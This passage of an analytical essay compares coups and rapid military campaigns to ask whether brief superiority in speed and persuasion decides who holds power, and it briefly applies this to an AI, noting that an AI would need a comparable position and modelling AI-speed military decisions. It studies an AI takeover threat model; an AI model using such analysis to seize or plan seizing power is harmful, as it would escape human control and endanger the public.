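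But nobody arrested Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of the Russian republic two months earlier. He reached the parliament building, and around midday he climbed onto a tank outside it and denounced the coup. At about five o'clock, the committee held a televised press conference at which the vice-president's hands visibly shook.

On Tuesday the crowds outside parliament grew, and the committee prepared to storm the building that night. Early on Wednesday, less than two days after the first announcement, the plotters called off the attack before it began. Later that morning the defence ministry ordered the troops out of Moscow. Gorbachev was back in the city early on Thursday.

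The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 suggests that superior force alone does not decide coups. According to Singh, as Orbach reports, the committee behind the coup was much stronger than Yeltsin's side. But Yeltsin and his allies used misinformation to convince the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men without support, and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The committee's members became almost certain that their own troops would disobey an order to attack. They cancelled the attack, and the coup collapsed soon afterward.

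In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz finds this case compelling because the coup failed even though all the high-level officers supported it. That is a slight overstatement, since the head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, opposed the coup. But the plotters did have the rank that usually goes with success.

The case doesn't clearly refute the comparison with battles, though. Luttwak's version of the comparison covers competence as well as strength, and leaving Yeltsin free to reach parliament was an obvious mistake. A faster committee might have detained him early that morning. Perhaps the soldiers would then have heard only one side and obeyed. Singh's account and Luttwak's both explain why the plotters lost, so the case gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

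Yeltsin was very good at the short contest, but he entered it with an elected office, a parliament building and a large public following. The army probably would have ignored a clever stranger who climbed onto a tank as he did.

### Turkey, July 2016

The Turkish attempt began at about ten in the evening on Friday 15 July, when soldiers blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus in Istanbul and military jets flew low over the capital, Ankara. About an hour later, the prime minister said on television that part of the military was attempting an illegal action. Soon after midnight, soldiers at TRT, the state broadcaster, made a newsreader announce that the armed forces had taken control of the country.

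This is close to what Singh would have recommended. But the plotters had failed to kill President Erdogan, and within about half an hour he was on CNN Türk, a private channel, by video call from an aide's iPhone, asking people to go out into the streets. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup. Soldiers later took over CNN Türk and the newspaper Hürriyet as well, but Erdogan landed in Istanbul before dawn. By about seven on Saturday morning, some nine hours after the coup began, soldiers on one of the bridges were surrendering.

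It is hard to say when the plotters lost. The call may have been the turning point, but Anderson, writing in the United States that Friday evening, described the coup as apparently still under way.

Orbach concludes that Singh's emphasis on the broadcast is out of date. In a country with many channels and social media, plotters can't make their success seem certain by capturing one station. He also thinks Singh was too quick to dismiss civilians, whose resistance played a large part in the plotters' defeat.

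Singh answers that the content of a message matters as well as control of the station. Hugo Chávez's 1992 coup attempt in Venezuela had widespread support, and Singh attributes its failure to a garbled message. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers can judge the broadcasts without knowing who won.

The Turkish case still fits the idea of a coordination game fairly well. A president who is alive, free and on television is strong evidence that the coup hasn't already succeeded. The opposition parties' statements were further evidence that the plotters lacked the support they claimed. Civilians may have mattered partly because soldiers could see them and guess how other soldiers would react to an order to fire on them.

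Rank may have mattered too, because the plotters acted outside the army's chain of command. So did the Turkish officers who failed in 1962 and 1963. But junior officers had taken power in Turkey in May 1960, so an attempt from below can succeed.

### Who gets believed

If coups depend on what people expect, the plotters' main problem is getting others to believe them. In several cases, whether others did depended on loyalties that long predated the coup. In Germany in 1944, both sides thought that soldiers steeped in Nazi ideology wouldn't follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. After it became clear that he had survived, the plotters kept telling fellow officers that the whole army was with them, but as Orbach puts it, "it just didn't sound credible".

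The Tokyo coup of 1936 went similarly. The plotters were mostly lieutenants and captains, but in the first few hours their allies among senior officers were better placed than their opponents, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join. Then the emperor, whose authority even the plotters regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the coup down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Defeating the plotters took three days only because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in central Tokyo.

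Orbach takes both cases as evidence against Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter. But the cases seem to support a combination of the two views. Ideology can decide a coordination game by shaping what each person expects the others to do. An officer in Tokyo who cared nothing for the emperor might still have abandoned the coup because he knew the other officers would obey the emperor.

Orbach also complains that Singh's sample, which starts in 1950, omits these cases and the interwar coups in Europe and China, and that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. Anderson similarly thinks that countries where bloodless coups are routine need a different analysis from countries like Chile, where the 1973 coup broke completely with what people considered legitimate. Officers who have lived through several coups have probably learned how coups unfold, but it is much less clear how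 officers would form expectations in a country that has never had one.

Ghana's 1967 coup attempt, one of Singh's own cases, raises another difficulty. He says that it nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled the messages and created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from resisting. But it ended when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters. The Strategy Bridge's reviewer thinks this shows that loyalty beat messaging. She also suggests that factors such as the government's legitimacy come first, because they affect whether plotters can get a convincing message out.

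### Speed, rank or the power to shape expectations

In Moscow, Turkey, Berlin and Tokyo, the plotters failed to detain someone who had more authority than they did. Speed would have helped them mainly by preventing that person from speaking. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, finds some support for this in data on coups from 1950 to 2017, which show that attempts were more likely to succeed if they captured the incumbent leader. The correlation doesn't prove that capture causes success, because strong and well-placed plotters are more likely to manage both. The Soviet plotters captured the incumbent but lost to someone else. Matthews also finds that leaders are probably less likely to be captured if they have already created a separate presidential guard, so plotters' ability to capture the leader quickly depends partly on what the government did beforehand.

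The decisive phase of a coup seems to reward the ability to shape expectations more than anything else, but that ability depends on rank and reputation as well as skill. Officers have much more reason to believe a general who says the army has changed sides than an anonymous speaker, however eloquent, because the general is in a position to know and to give orders. Rank alone wasn't enough in Moscow, where the plotters lost their advantage by hesitating.

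This partly supports the idea that superiority in a short contest could decide who holds power. In the model, a fall in the cost of joining from 0.6 to 0.3 changes the result for every regime with a strength between 0.4 and 0.7, which may be a large share of the governments plotters would consider attacking. It makes no difference to a regime with a strength of 0.8. An exceptionally fast and persuasive group could probably win some contests that an ordinary group would lose, but only if it had people whom officers were ready to believe.

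The defenders could use the same skills. Yeltsin and Erdogan both won by reaching an audience before the plotters persuaded it that the coup had succeeded, and Erdogan needed only a phone and a television channel willing to put him on air.

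## How much preparation lies behind a coup that is over in hours?

Late in the evening of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but 190 of its 300 members got in and, at about one in the morning, voted to demand that he lift it. His cabinet lifted it before dawn. Martial law lasted about six hours, according to Yeni Şafak's *South Korea court sentences ex-President Yoon to life for martial law bid*, but the vote probably settled the contest in under three hours.

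Yoon was already president, so this was a failed self-coup. It is still some of the best evidence on how much preparation can lie behind such a short contest, because police seized phones and a notebook, and the courts have had two years to go through them. Investigators and judges disagree about when the preparation began, with answers ranging from two days to more than a year before the declaration.

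### Two days, three months or a year

In December 2025 Cho Eun-suk, a special counsel (an independent prosecutor), announced that Yoon and his military associates had been scheming since before October 2023. By his account, reported in Newsday (2025), they used the time to move associates into key military posts, remove a defence minister who opposed the plan, and give dinners to win over commanders.

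For that date, Cho relied heavily on a notebook belonging to Noh Sang-won, a former head of the military's intelligence command. Police found it on a desk at his mother's house. It contains notes about detaining people and the names of two officers whom Yoon promoted to top posts in late 2023. Cho's team argued that Noh must have written it before those promotions.

The court that sentenced Yoon to life for insurrection in February 2026 didn't believe this part of the case. According to *지귀연 판결문 부정한 이진관 재판부...누구 말이 맞을까*, from the South Korean news site OhmyNews, the judges noted that two other commanders got their posts at the same time but aren't mentioned in the notebook. They also thought that a man who had been planning an insurrection for a year wouldn't have left the proof on a desk. They found that preparation began on 1 December, when Yoon told his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun,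 to get martial law ready. The Asia Business Daily's *'Insurrection Ringleader' Yoon Gets Life in First Trial* reported that they called the measures "too crude" to have been long in preparation.

Four months later, another panel of judges at the same court drew the opposite conclusion from the same notebook. In the trial of Yoon's former justice minister, Park Sung-jae, they found that preparation had begun in 2023 at the latest. They thought the handwriting was crude because Noh had been scribbling down what Kim told him. As for the desk, the conspirators probably hadn't thought detectives would come, because a self-coup had seemed so unlikely to fail.

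Cho's team also argues, without relying on the notebook, that Yoon must have decided by 9 November 2024, Kim Hee-ri (2026) reports in *내란 특검 “尹 장기간 사전준비 계엄… 1심, 국헌문란 협소하게 판단”*. By their account, he met commanders that day to check that their units were ready, and one commander wrote a list of people to arrest.

The latest judgment, of 4 December 2026, falls between the extremes. The Seoul High Court sentenced Yoon to 23 years for sending drones over North Korea, which he had approved to create the conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The judges also found that Kim had been making detailed preparations through Noh since about September 2024, and that the defendants had kept meeting commanders and discussing martial law. They relied partly on memos from the phone of Yeo In-hyung, who ran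 military counterintelligence. OhmyNews reports in *'북한 도발 유도' 징역 23년, 윤석열 웃으며 "고생했다"* that one of the three judges dissented. He thought the drone flights were themselves preparation for the insurrection, so prosecutors had charged the same conduct twice.

| Who | Date of finding | Start of preparation | Time before the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special counsel | December 2025 | Before October 2023 | More than a year |
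| Court that tried Yoon for insurrection | February 2026 | 1 December 2024 | Two days |
| Court that tried Park | June 2026 | 2023 at the latest | At least 11 months |
| High Court, drone case | December 2026 | About September 2024 | About three months |

These dates could still change. Yoon and Kim intend to appeal against the drone judgment. The Supreme Court has ruled that the martial law was an insurrection (Hong, 2026, *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나*), but the High Court will not rule on Yoon's life sentence until 26 January 2027. In October, the High Court cut Park's sentence from 25 years to nine (The Korea Times, 2026, *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years*). It convicted him over orders he gave his officials to carry out the decree, and those orders are compatible with any of the dates in the table. In May, a second special counsel's team said it had found signs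 of preparation at the counterintelligence command from the first half of 2024 (Financial News, 2026).

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as preparation. A president could talk about martial law for a year, have his minister work on it for three months, and decide on it two days beforehand. But this doesn't reconcile the first two courts, because the judges in Yoon's trial rejected the claim that he and Kim had discussed martial law in 2023. For now, three months seems the best-supported figure, because a higher court arrived at it using evidence that went well beyond the disputed notebook.

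A coup's crudeness is weak evidence that it was planned quickly, because people can prepare badly for a long time. One way to prepare badly is to tell very few people, as Yoon seems to have done. He called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before the declaration, and several later testified that he only informed them of it. He called nine others too late or not at all, according to Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The secrecy probably helped the plan survive until December, but it also meant he learned how much support he had only after he acted.

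There is much less dispute about what Yoon had at his disposal. By that night he had been commander-in-chief for two and a half years, and the generals in charge of counterintelligence, the special forces and the capital's garrison had held their posts for about a year. They would have taken his calls whether he chose them with martial law in mind, as Cho argues, or appointed them for other reasons and only later decided to use them, as the judges in his trial concluded.

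### A plan and a position

A *plan* here is a scheme for a particular seizure of power. A *position* is what someone can already draw on, such as rank, troops, access to key buildings, and the trust of colleagues. Either can exist without the other. For example, an officer who decides on impulse to overthrow the government has no real plan, but he still has a regiment that has obeyed him for years.

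Luttwak, quoted by Anderson, thought that coups were unpredictable because they depend on the ambitions of "a few strategically well placed individuals". Observers can often list these people in advance, but it is much harder to know which of them will become ambitious, or when.

Officers in several services had conspired for months before Chile's coup of 1973, but Augusto Pinochet, who gained most from it, joined late. The navy seized the port of Valparaíso early on 11 September, the air force bombed the presidential palace around noon, and President Salvador Allende was dead by mid-afternoon. The CIA had funded Allende's opponents for years, although a US Senate inquiry later found no evidence that Americans took a direct part in the coup.

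The conspirators' main obstacle was the army's commander, Carlos Prats, who believed that soldiers should obey the constitution. When a tank regiment attacked the palace on its own in June, he put the revolt down within hours. He resigned in August after losing the support of his generals, and Allende replaced him with Augusto Pinochet, whom he thought loyal.

Pinochet had commanded the army for 19 days when the coup took place. By most accounts he committed himself only on 9 September, when the other plotters pressed him for an answer. He later claimed to have been planning the coup for much longer, which historians generally doubt. If they are right, he contributed almost nothing to the plan. But the people who had been plotting for months badly needed the army's commander, who had served in it for four decades, and he became the dictator rather than any of them.

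The Japanese novelist Yukio Mishima planned his coup attempt for months but had almost no position from which to carry it out. In November 1970, he and four members of his private militia took a general hostage at a military headquarters in Tokyo. From the balcony, Mishima called on the soldiers below to rise up against the constitution, but they jeered at him, and he went back inside and killed himself. His fame got him an audience but gave the soldiers no reason to think anybody would follow him. He may never have expected to succeed, so this is an imperfect test.

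### Coups that began as something else

If a coup can grow out of a protest within a day, it can't require a long plan. This may have happened in Sierra Leone in 1992. On 29 April, a group of young officers led by Captain Valentine Strasser, who was 25, arrived in the capital, Freetown, from the front line of the civil war. In one common account, they had come to complain about missing pay and poor supplies, and found themselves in charge after President Joseph Momoh fled to Guinea. In other accounts, they had meant to remove him all along.

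The evidence for improvisation is better in Mali. On 21 March 2012, soldiers mutinied at Kati, a garrison town about 15 kilometres from the capital, Bamako. They were furious about the government's handling of a war against rebels in the north, and a visit from the defence minister made things worse. By that night they had taken over the state broadcaster and attacked the presidential palace. President Amadou Toumani Touré escaped, and the next morning soldiers under Captain Amadou Sanogo announced that they had taken power. Voters were due to choose Touré's successor about five weeks later, so an elaborate plot to remove him seems rather unlikely, though some officers may have wanted to stop the election.

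Even if nobody planned either coup before that day, the captains already had armed men with them who shared their grievances. In Mali their barracks was also close to the palace, and equally angry soldiers in a distant desert garrison could hardly have done the same thing that night. In both countries the president had lost so much support in the army that few soldiers would fight for him. The mutineers didn't deliberately cause that, so it is odd to call it their preparation, but it probably helped them as much as a plan would have.

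People still argue about how much of Romania's 1989 change of power was spontaneous. On 22 December, after a week of protests that began in Timișoara, the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled his party's headquarters by helicopter. That evening a group calling itself the National Salvation Front announced on television that it was taking over. Its leader, Ion Iliescu, was a former senior Communist whom Ceaușescu had sidelined and who was then running a publishing house.

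Iliescu maintained that the Front came together that day. Others suspected that an existing conspiracy had taken advantage of the revolt, or even started it, and they had some evidence. Months earlier, Radio Free Europe had received appeals in the name of a National Salvation Front. On 22 December, a camera recorded Nicolae Militaru, a retired general in Iliescu's group, saying that the Front had existed for six months. The following year, Militaru and Silviu Brucan, another founding member, said publicly that officers and officials had been plotting against Ceaușescu for years.

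That makes it fairly likely that some of these men had conspired, but it falls well short of showing that they caused the protests or that their plot brought Ceaușescu down. The crowds and the army's change of sides are enough to explain his flight. Perhaps the conspirators had a plan they never got to use, and it left behind a group of people who already trusted one another. Iliescu commanded no troops and held no important office, but officers and officials knew who he was and could imagine him as head of state, which helped him greatly that afternoon.

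### The defenders' preparation

Rulers also prepare, by taking measures to stop officers from uniting against them, which political scientists call *coup-proofing*. A ruler can give the most important commands to relatives, transfer officers before they build a following, or have several intelligence services watch the army and one another. Some rulers also keep a second armed force outside the army's chain of command. The Saudi royal family, for example, has long had a National Guard that recruits largely from loyal tribes.

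Almost all of this is slow work. A president can't create a loyal guard on the day of a coup. If coups are coordination games, coup-proofing works partly by making it dangerous for officers to find out what their colleagues think. Two officers who each suspect the other of reporting to the secret police will keep quiet, and may never discover that they both hate the government.

Coup-proofing can also provoke the officers it is meant to restrain. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a separate guard regiment with better equipment than the regular army. This was among the grievances of the officers who overthrew him in 1966. Mali's presidential guard got Touré out of his palace alive but couldn't keep him in office. At the end of April, its paratroopers tried to reverse the coup and failed.

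South Korea's counterintelligence command was an institution of this kind, since its job included watching the army for disloyalty. Chun Doo-hwan was running its predecessor when he took control of the army in 1979, and Yeo was running the command in 2024. Because such an agency watches officers on behalf of the president, it offers little protection against a president who tries to seize power, and its leader is well placed to attempt the same.

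A different kind of preparation worked better. South Korea's 1987 constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members votes to end it. Its drafters didn't need to foresee Yoon's declaration 37 years later for the rule to work against it. The members who climbed fences to reach the chamber were quick and brave, but they also knew exactly what to do there. Without the rule, they would have had to persuade soldiers, officials and the public that their vote should count, with troops already in the building.

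### The plots that are missing

All these cases came into the open. Many plots never do, and datasets that count only open attempts, such as Powell and Thyne's, leave them out.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, records conspiracies as well as attempted coups. Its current dataset, which runs from 1945 to early 2026, contains 1,161 events: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. It includes coups by rebels and others outside the army, so its totals aren't comparable with Powell and Thyne's. Of the plots that reached an open attempt, 54% succeeded. If the conspiracies are counted as failures, the success rate drops to 41%.

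The true number of conspiracies is almost certainly higher. An older Cline Center release, covering events through 2023, contained 205 conspiracies among exactly 1,000 events. The current release covers only a few more years.

| Outcome | Older release | Current release | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful coups | 443 | 472 | 7% |
| Failed attempts | 352 | 408 | 16% |
| Conspiracies | 205 | 281 | 37% |

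Conspiracies come to light at about three or four a year in these data, so most of the 76 extra ones are probably old plots that researchers have only recently found or accepted. A few arrests in a barracks are easier to overlook than a new government. The Cline Center also describes this category as "thwarted conspiracies", which suggests that a plot counts only if somebody stopped it. If three colonels discussed a coup for six months and then dropped the idea, probably nobody recorded it. Governments may also have invented some of the recorded plots, which would make the count too high.

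These missing plots bias any estimate of how much preparation coups involve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot has a 10% risk of discovery or collapse each month. About 73% of plots that need three months would survive to an open attempt, but only 23% of those that need 14 months. For every long plot that reached an open attempt, three or four others would have been discovered or collapsed first. Anyone who studied only open attempts would underestimate how often people plot for a long time and overestimate how well long plotting works.

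Similarly, Mali and perhaps Sierra Leone show that a mutiny can turn into a successful coup, but not how often this happens. Mali's mutiny is famous because it brought down a president. Soldiers have mutinied over pay and conditions many times without taking power, and the data don't count those mutinies as failed coups unless the soldiers tried to remove the executive.

The people involved also have reasons to misreport how long they prepared. Pinochet wanted to look like the author of the coup rather than a late recruit, while Iliescu had good reason to describe a popular revolution rather than a plot. In South Korea, a long conspiracy would make Yoon's crime look worse. Financial News (2026) reported that after his life sentence he said it was at least a relief that the judges had rejected the special counsel's "fictional and delusional claim". His relief is a reason to give phone memos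 more weight than anyone's recollections, though it doesn't show that the claim is true.

### What had to exist beforehand

A long plan seems to be unnecessary. Mali's soldiers probably didn't have one, and Pinochet benefited greatly from a plan that other people had made. Some planning is hard to avoid when several forces have to move on the same morning, as they did in Chile. But officers trained to organise such things needed only a few months for it, and no special ability to foresee events. Kim apparently spent about as long preparing in South Korea, and the attempt failed within hours.

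A position inside the state is much harder to do without. This is partly true by definition, because a coup in the strict sense has to come from inside the state. Comparing plotters with stronger and weaker positions gives better evidence. Senior officers succeed more often than junior ones, although the reasons are disputed, and Mishima, a civilian, failed. The captains in Mali and Sierra Leone show that a fairly modest position can be enough against a government that hardly anyone will defend.

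Acquiring such a position usually takes years, but those years needn't involve any plotting. Most officers who led coups presumably joined the army for a career, and would have earned the same promotions and made the same friends if no opportunity had ever come. So the objection that quick coups depend on brilliant long-range planning looks weak. The objection that they depend on being well placed is much stronger, because in none of these cases did an outsider take power just by performing better for a few hours. This second objection would also apply to an AI, unless the AI could reach a comparable position by a quicker route than a career.

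## Do lightning military campaigns win wars?

A coup has to start inside the state, but an army can attack from outside. Several armies have taken only weeks to beat countries about as strong as their own, with no allies in the enemy government. If they won by deciding and acting faster than the defenders, a few days of superiority might be enough to take power, even from outside the state.

### How long wars last

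Most wars between states are fairly short. Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) puts the median at about four months and finds that 72% of interstate wars over the past two centuries ended within a year. freerangestats.info's *Durations of wars* (2026), a self-described amateur's analysis of the widely used Correlates of War dataset, gives a median of 139 days and finds no trend in length between 1823 and 2003. The political scientist Chris Blattman, quoted in Woods and Wong's *If wars are so costly, why do we keep fighting them?*, thinks the average war lasted less than two months. He may be counting brief clashes that the datasets leave out.

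*How Does It End?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 26% of interstate wars since 1946 ended in less than 30 days, and that those lasted eight days on average. But a war can end quickly without anyone winning. The 1969 "Football War" between El Salvador and Honduras lasted four days and left their border dispute unresolved. *How wars end* (2022), from the Dutch research institute HCSS, counts 63 interstate wars between 1946 and 2005 and finds a decisive outcome in only about 21% of them. If that is right, at most about a fifth of those wars ended in quick, decisive victories, and probably fewer, because some decisive victories were slow.

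These figures are rough. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) counts only 38 interstate wars since 1946, with an average length of 2.1 years. Much of the difference comes from definitions, since Correlates of War requires 1,000 battle deaths and other lists require as few as 25 in a year. The higher threshold leaves out some of the quickest conquests, such as the Soviet-led occupation of Czechoslovakia in 1968, which took about two days and met little armed resistance. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014) found that more than 30% of the wars in the Correlates of War list needed corrections to basic facts, such as who started the war or who won it. Sources can also disagree about whether a war has ended. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April 2026, 39 days into their war, but freerangestats.info counted the war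 as continuing on day 74 because of a blockade.

CSIS warns that the chance to end a war shrinks after the first 30 days, and *How initiators end their wars*, which covers 104 wars between 1816 and 1991, finds that the side that starts a war tends to do worse the longer it lasts. These findings do not by themselves show that speed wins wars, because the wars that are easiest to end drop out of the data first. Suppose half of all wars have a 50% chance of ending in any given month, and the other half have a 2% chance. After three months, nearly nine in ten of the wars still going will be of the second kind. The chance of ending a war will seem to fall over time, even though no war has become harder to end.

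Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, modelled how strategy, terrain, military strength and type of government affected how long wars lasted. They found that, after accounting for these factors, the time a war had already lasted made no difference to its chance of ending. Strategic surprise had little effect on the length of wars on average, which counts against the view that catching the enemy unprepared makes a war short.

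*Predictions of War Duration* (2025) goes further and argues that the length of a war is close to random. Its main evidence is a chart that groups wars by length in whole years, which puts a war of six days together with one of 11 months. It also relies on error figures for Bennett and Stam's forecasts that they had already corrected in *Revisiting Predictions of War Duration* (2009). Their model does predict better than a naive guess.

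### Four campaigns

Averages can't show what decided any particular war, so the table compares two famous quick victories with a failed attempt and the sudden end of a long civil war.

| Campaign | Preparation | Decisive phase | What turned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany against France, 1940 | Seven months of planning, after seven years of rearmament | Ten days to reach the Channel, six weeks to the armistice | The Allies' best troops were in Belgium, with no reserve behind them |
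| Israel against Egypt, Jordan and Syria, June 1967 | Three weeks of crisis, after years of practice | About three hours in the air, six days in all | Egypt lost its air force, then ordered a retreat |
| Russia against Kyiv, 2022 | 11 months | Ten days planned; Russia gave up after about five weeks | Ukraine's government stayed and its army recovered |
| Rebels against the Syrian government, 2024 | About a year of planning, after more than four years of rebuilding | 11 days | Soldiers stopped fighting |

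In May 1940 the Allies had more tanks than Germany. But they expected the main attack to come through Belgium and sent their best mobile forces there. The Germans drove through the wooded Ardennes hills further south, crossed the river Meuse around Sedan on 13 May and reached the sea a week later, cutting off the Allied forces in Belgium. The German plan was less than three months old. Some generals had thought an earlier version would lead to a stalemate, and the Belgians had captured part of it in January after a German aircraft made a forced landing.

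Slow decisions hurt the French. They had tanks near Sedan that could have attacked the German bridgehead on the first evening, but they didn't counterattack until the next morning, after German tanks had started to cross. The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, worked from a headquarters without a radio. But when Winston Churchill asked him on 16 May where his strategic reserve was, he said there was none. The army best suited to that role had gone to help the Dutch. From then on, even an excellent commander with instant communications would have had few troops to command.

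Even so, France could have kept fighting. It still had a navy and an empire, and some ministers wanted to carry on from North Africa. Philippe Pétain, who became prime minister on 16 June, thought the war was lost and asked for an armistice the next day. Britain, protected by the Channel, refused to make peace, and Germany lost the war five years later.

Israel's victory in 1967 is better evidence for speed. On the morning of 5 June, its aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Because Israeli crews had practised for years, they could refuel and rearm a jet in under ten minutes, which let a fairly small air force attack repeatedly before the Egyptians recovered.

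The following day Egypt's commander, Abdel Hakim Amer, ordered his army out of the Sinai desert with almost no plan for the withdrawal. Several units that could have held their ground joined a chaotic retreat, and Israeli aircraft attacked them on the roads. The collapse was partly due to panic in the high command. Israel took a large amount of territory but didn't take power in Egypt. President Nasser announced his resignation, withdrew it after huge crowds demanded that he stay, and was fighting Israel again within two years.

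Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2022 was a more direct attempt to take over a state. Russia began to build up its forces in March 2021 and planned to invade over ten days, occupy the country, and annex it by August 2022, according to The Odessa Journal's summary of *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), a study for the British defence institute RUSI. EA WorldView adds that a directorate of the FSB, Russia's security service, drew up the plan from July 2021, and that its surveys encouraged the Kremlin to go ahead. The Russians meant to spare power stations and railways because they expected to need them during the occupation, according to RUSI's *Russia’s vicious tactics in Ukraine serve only to further expose its weakness* (2022). *The First Phase of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), from CCW, a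 research centre at Oxford, cites a victory article that a Russian news agency released by mistake, and infers from it that Russia aimed to secure Kyiv in two days.

Russia's deception drew Ukrainian forces away from the capital, and Russia had a 12-to-1 advantage north of Kyiv, The Insider reports from the same study. But the secrecy was so strict that even deputy chiefs of the Russian general staff learned of the plan only days in advance. LB.ua's *Russia supposed to annex Ukraine by August 2022* (2022) reports that this left Russian units unprepared to carry out the plan.

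Zabrodskyi and colleagues call the first three days "Shock and Mutual Surprise" and date the battle for Kyiv from the fourth day to the 37th. During those first days, President Volodymyr Zelensky refused to leave and filmed himself in the street with his ministers, and Ukrainian troops kept Russia from flying reinforcements into an airport near the city. Russia had counted on a quick collapse, and when none came, its columns began to run short of supplies. CSIS's *Russia’s Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* attributes Russia's failure to poor planning, logistics and low readiness, as well as Ukrainian resistance and Western aid.

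The RUSI study relies on data from Ukraine's general staff, and two of its authors are Ukrainian, so it may overstate how well the defence performed. The case is also an imperfect test of short-horizon superiority, because Russia had surprise and numbers but its troops often fought badly. A believer in the strong thesis could fairly say that the better performer won. Still, the case shows that an attacker can achieve surprise and overwhelming local strength and fail if the defenders get a few days to recover.

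### Why did Syria's army collapse?

On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) attacked government forces in north-western Syria. By 30 November they had taken most of Aleppo, one of the country's two largest cities. They took Hama on 5 December, and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia on 8 December, after more than 13 years of civil war.

HTS had prepared well. Since a ceasefire in 2020 it had governed its own province, trained a more disciplined army and built drones. One of its commanders, Abu Hassan al-Hamwi, told *The Guardian* that December that planning the offensive had taken about a year. But the rebels probably didn't expect to reach Damascus within a fortnight. By many accounts they were at first aiming for the countryside around Aleppo and kept going when they met little resistance.

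The rebels' skill in battle does not seem to fully explain the collapse of Assad's army. Government troops around Hama fought hard for several days and lost. But in the south and east, many units abandoned their posts before HTS came anywhere near them, and local rebels from the south were among the first to enter Damascus. It is hard to explain why those units left by the fighting at Hama alone, unless the soldiers took the defeat there as a sign that they would lose the war.

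Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had helped save Assad earlier in Syria's civil war. Many of Assad's soldiers were underpaid conscripts, and he ordered a 50% pay rise only on 4 December, far too late. Most likely, the rebels outfought the army in the north, and everyone else then concluded from the news that nobody would defend the government, much as a coup can succeed because people expect it to. The speed of HTS, the main rebel group, mattered because it left Assad no time to prove them wrong. It might have mattered much less two years earlier, when his allies could still have sent help.

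### Deciding faster than the enemy

Soldiers usually credit John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, with the idea that faster decisions win. In briefings from the 1970s onward, he described fighting as a repeated cycle, called the OODA loop, in which each side observes the situation, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. A side that completes the cycle faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished responding to the previous one. The opponent's orders then arrive too late to be useful, and after enough of this the opponent becomes confused and collapses.

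France in 1940 fits this description fairly well, as Boyd thought. Stephen Robinson, in *The Blind Strategist* (2021), objects that Boyd took much of his history from German generals' memoirs and from writers who trusted them. Those generals had good reason to credit their victories to a superior method and blame their defeats on Hitler. Frans Osinga, who wrote a sympathetic study of Boyd's ideas, complains that admirers reduce them to raw speed. Boyd put more weight on orientation than on speed, and an army that misunderstands the situation may only make its mistakes sooner. The Russian columns heading for Kyiv, for example, moved early and fast on the assumption that Ukraine would hardly resist.

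Armies also spend more time carrying out decisions than making them. In an invented example, an attacker must complete five stages to reach a capital. Each takes three hours of decisions and 21 hours of moving, fighting and refuelling, so the attacker arrives after 120 hours. An AI system that made every decision instantly would cut this only to 105 hours.

| Time the defender needs to bring up a strong reserve | Attacker at normal speed (120 hours) | Attacker with instant decisions (105 hours) |
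|---|---|---|
| 96 hours | Fails | Fails |
| 110 hours | Fails | Succeeds |
| No reserve available | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Instant decisions change the result only in the middle row, and only if the defender doesn't speed up as well. They would matter more where deciding takes up more of the time, as in air defence. An AI might also choose better routes or waste less fuel, but the speed of trucks and tanks would still limit how quickly it could win a ground war.

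### Attackers who expect to win, and defenders who recover

John Mearsheimer, in *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), explains why lightning campaigns seem to have such a good record. He argues that leaders seldom start a major war if they expect a long struggle of attrition. Deterrence is most likely to fail when they think they can win by *blitzkrieg*, in which the attacker breaks through at one point and drives deep into the rear, so that the defending army can no longer function and does not have to be destroyed piece by piece. Germany's generals were reluctant to attack France in autumn 1939 and much more willing once they had the Ardennes plan.

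Attackers pick their moment, as plotters do, so their successes don't show what would happen if they attacked at random times. They also misjudge the moment. Weisiger notes the conventional view that the countries that went to war in 1914 expected a quick, decisive victory. The record of lightning campaigns looks worse if it includes long wars that at least one side intended to be short.

Stephen Biddle puts more weight on the defenders. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that how armies use their forces matters more than how many soldiers they have or how advanced their weapons are. Attackers can survive modern firepower by using cover, spreading out and coordinating infantry, tanks and artillery. Defenders can usually contain even a skilful attack if they hide their troops, place them in several lines over a deep area and keep strong reserves. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, three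 British armoured divisions with enormous air support attacked such a defence near Caen and failed to break through. The French position behind Sedan was shallower and had little behind it.

Biddle's account also suggests why the same methods can succeed against one country and fail against another. In June 1941, Germany attacked the Soviet Union with much the same methods it had used in France. Its forces advanced hundreds of kilometres and took around three million prisoners by the end of the year, far more than in France. But the Soviet Union had room to retreat, raised new armies faster than German planners had thought possible, and moved factories east. The Germans were still outside Moscow in December, when those new armies counterattacked.

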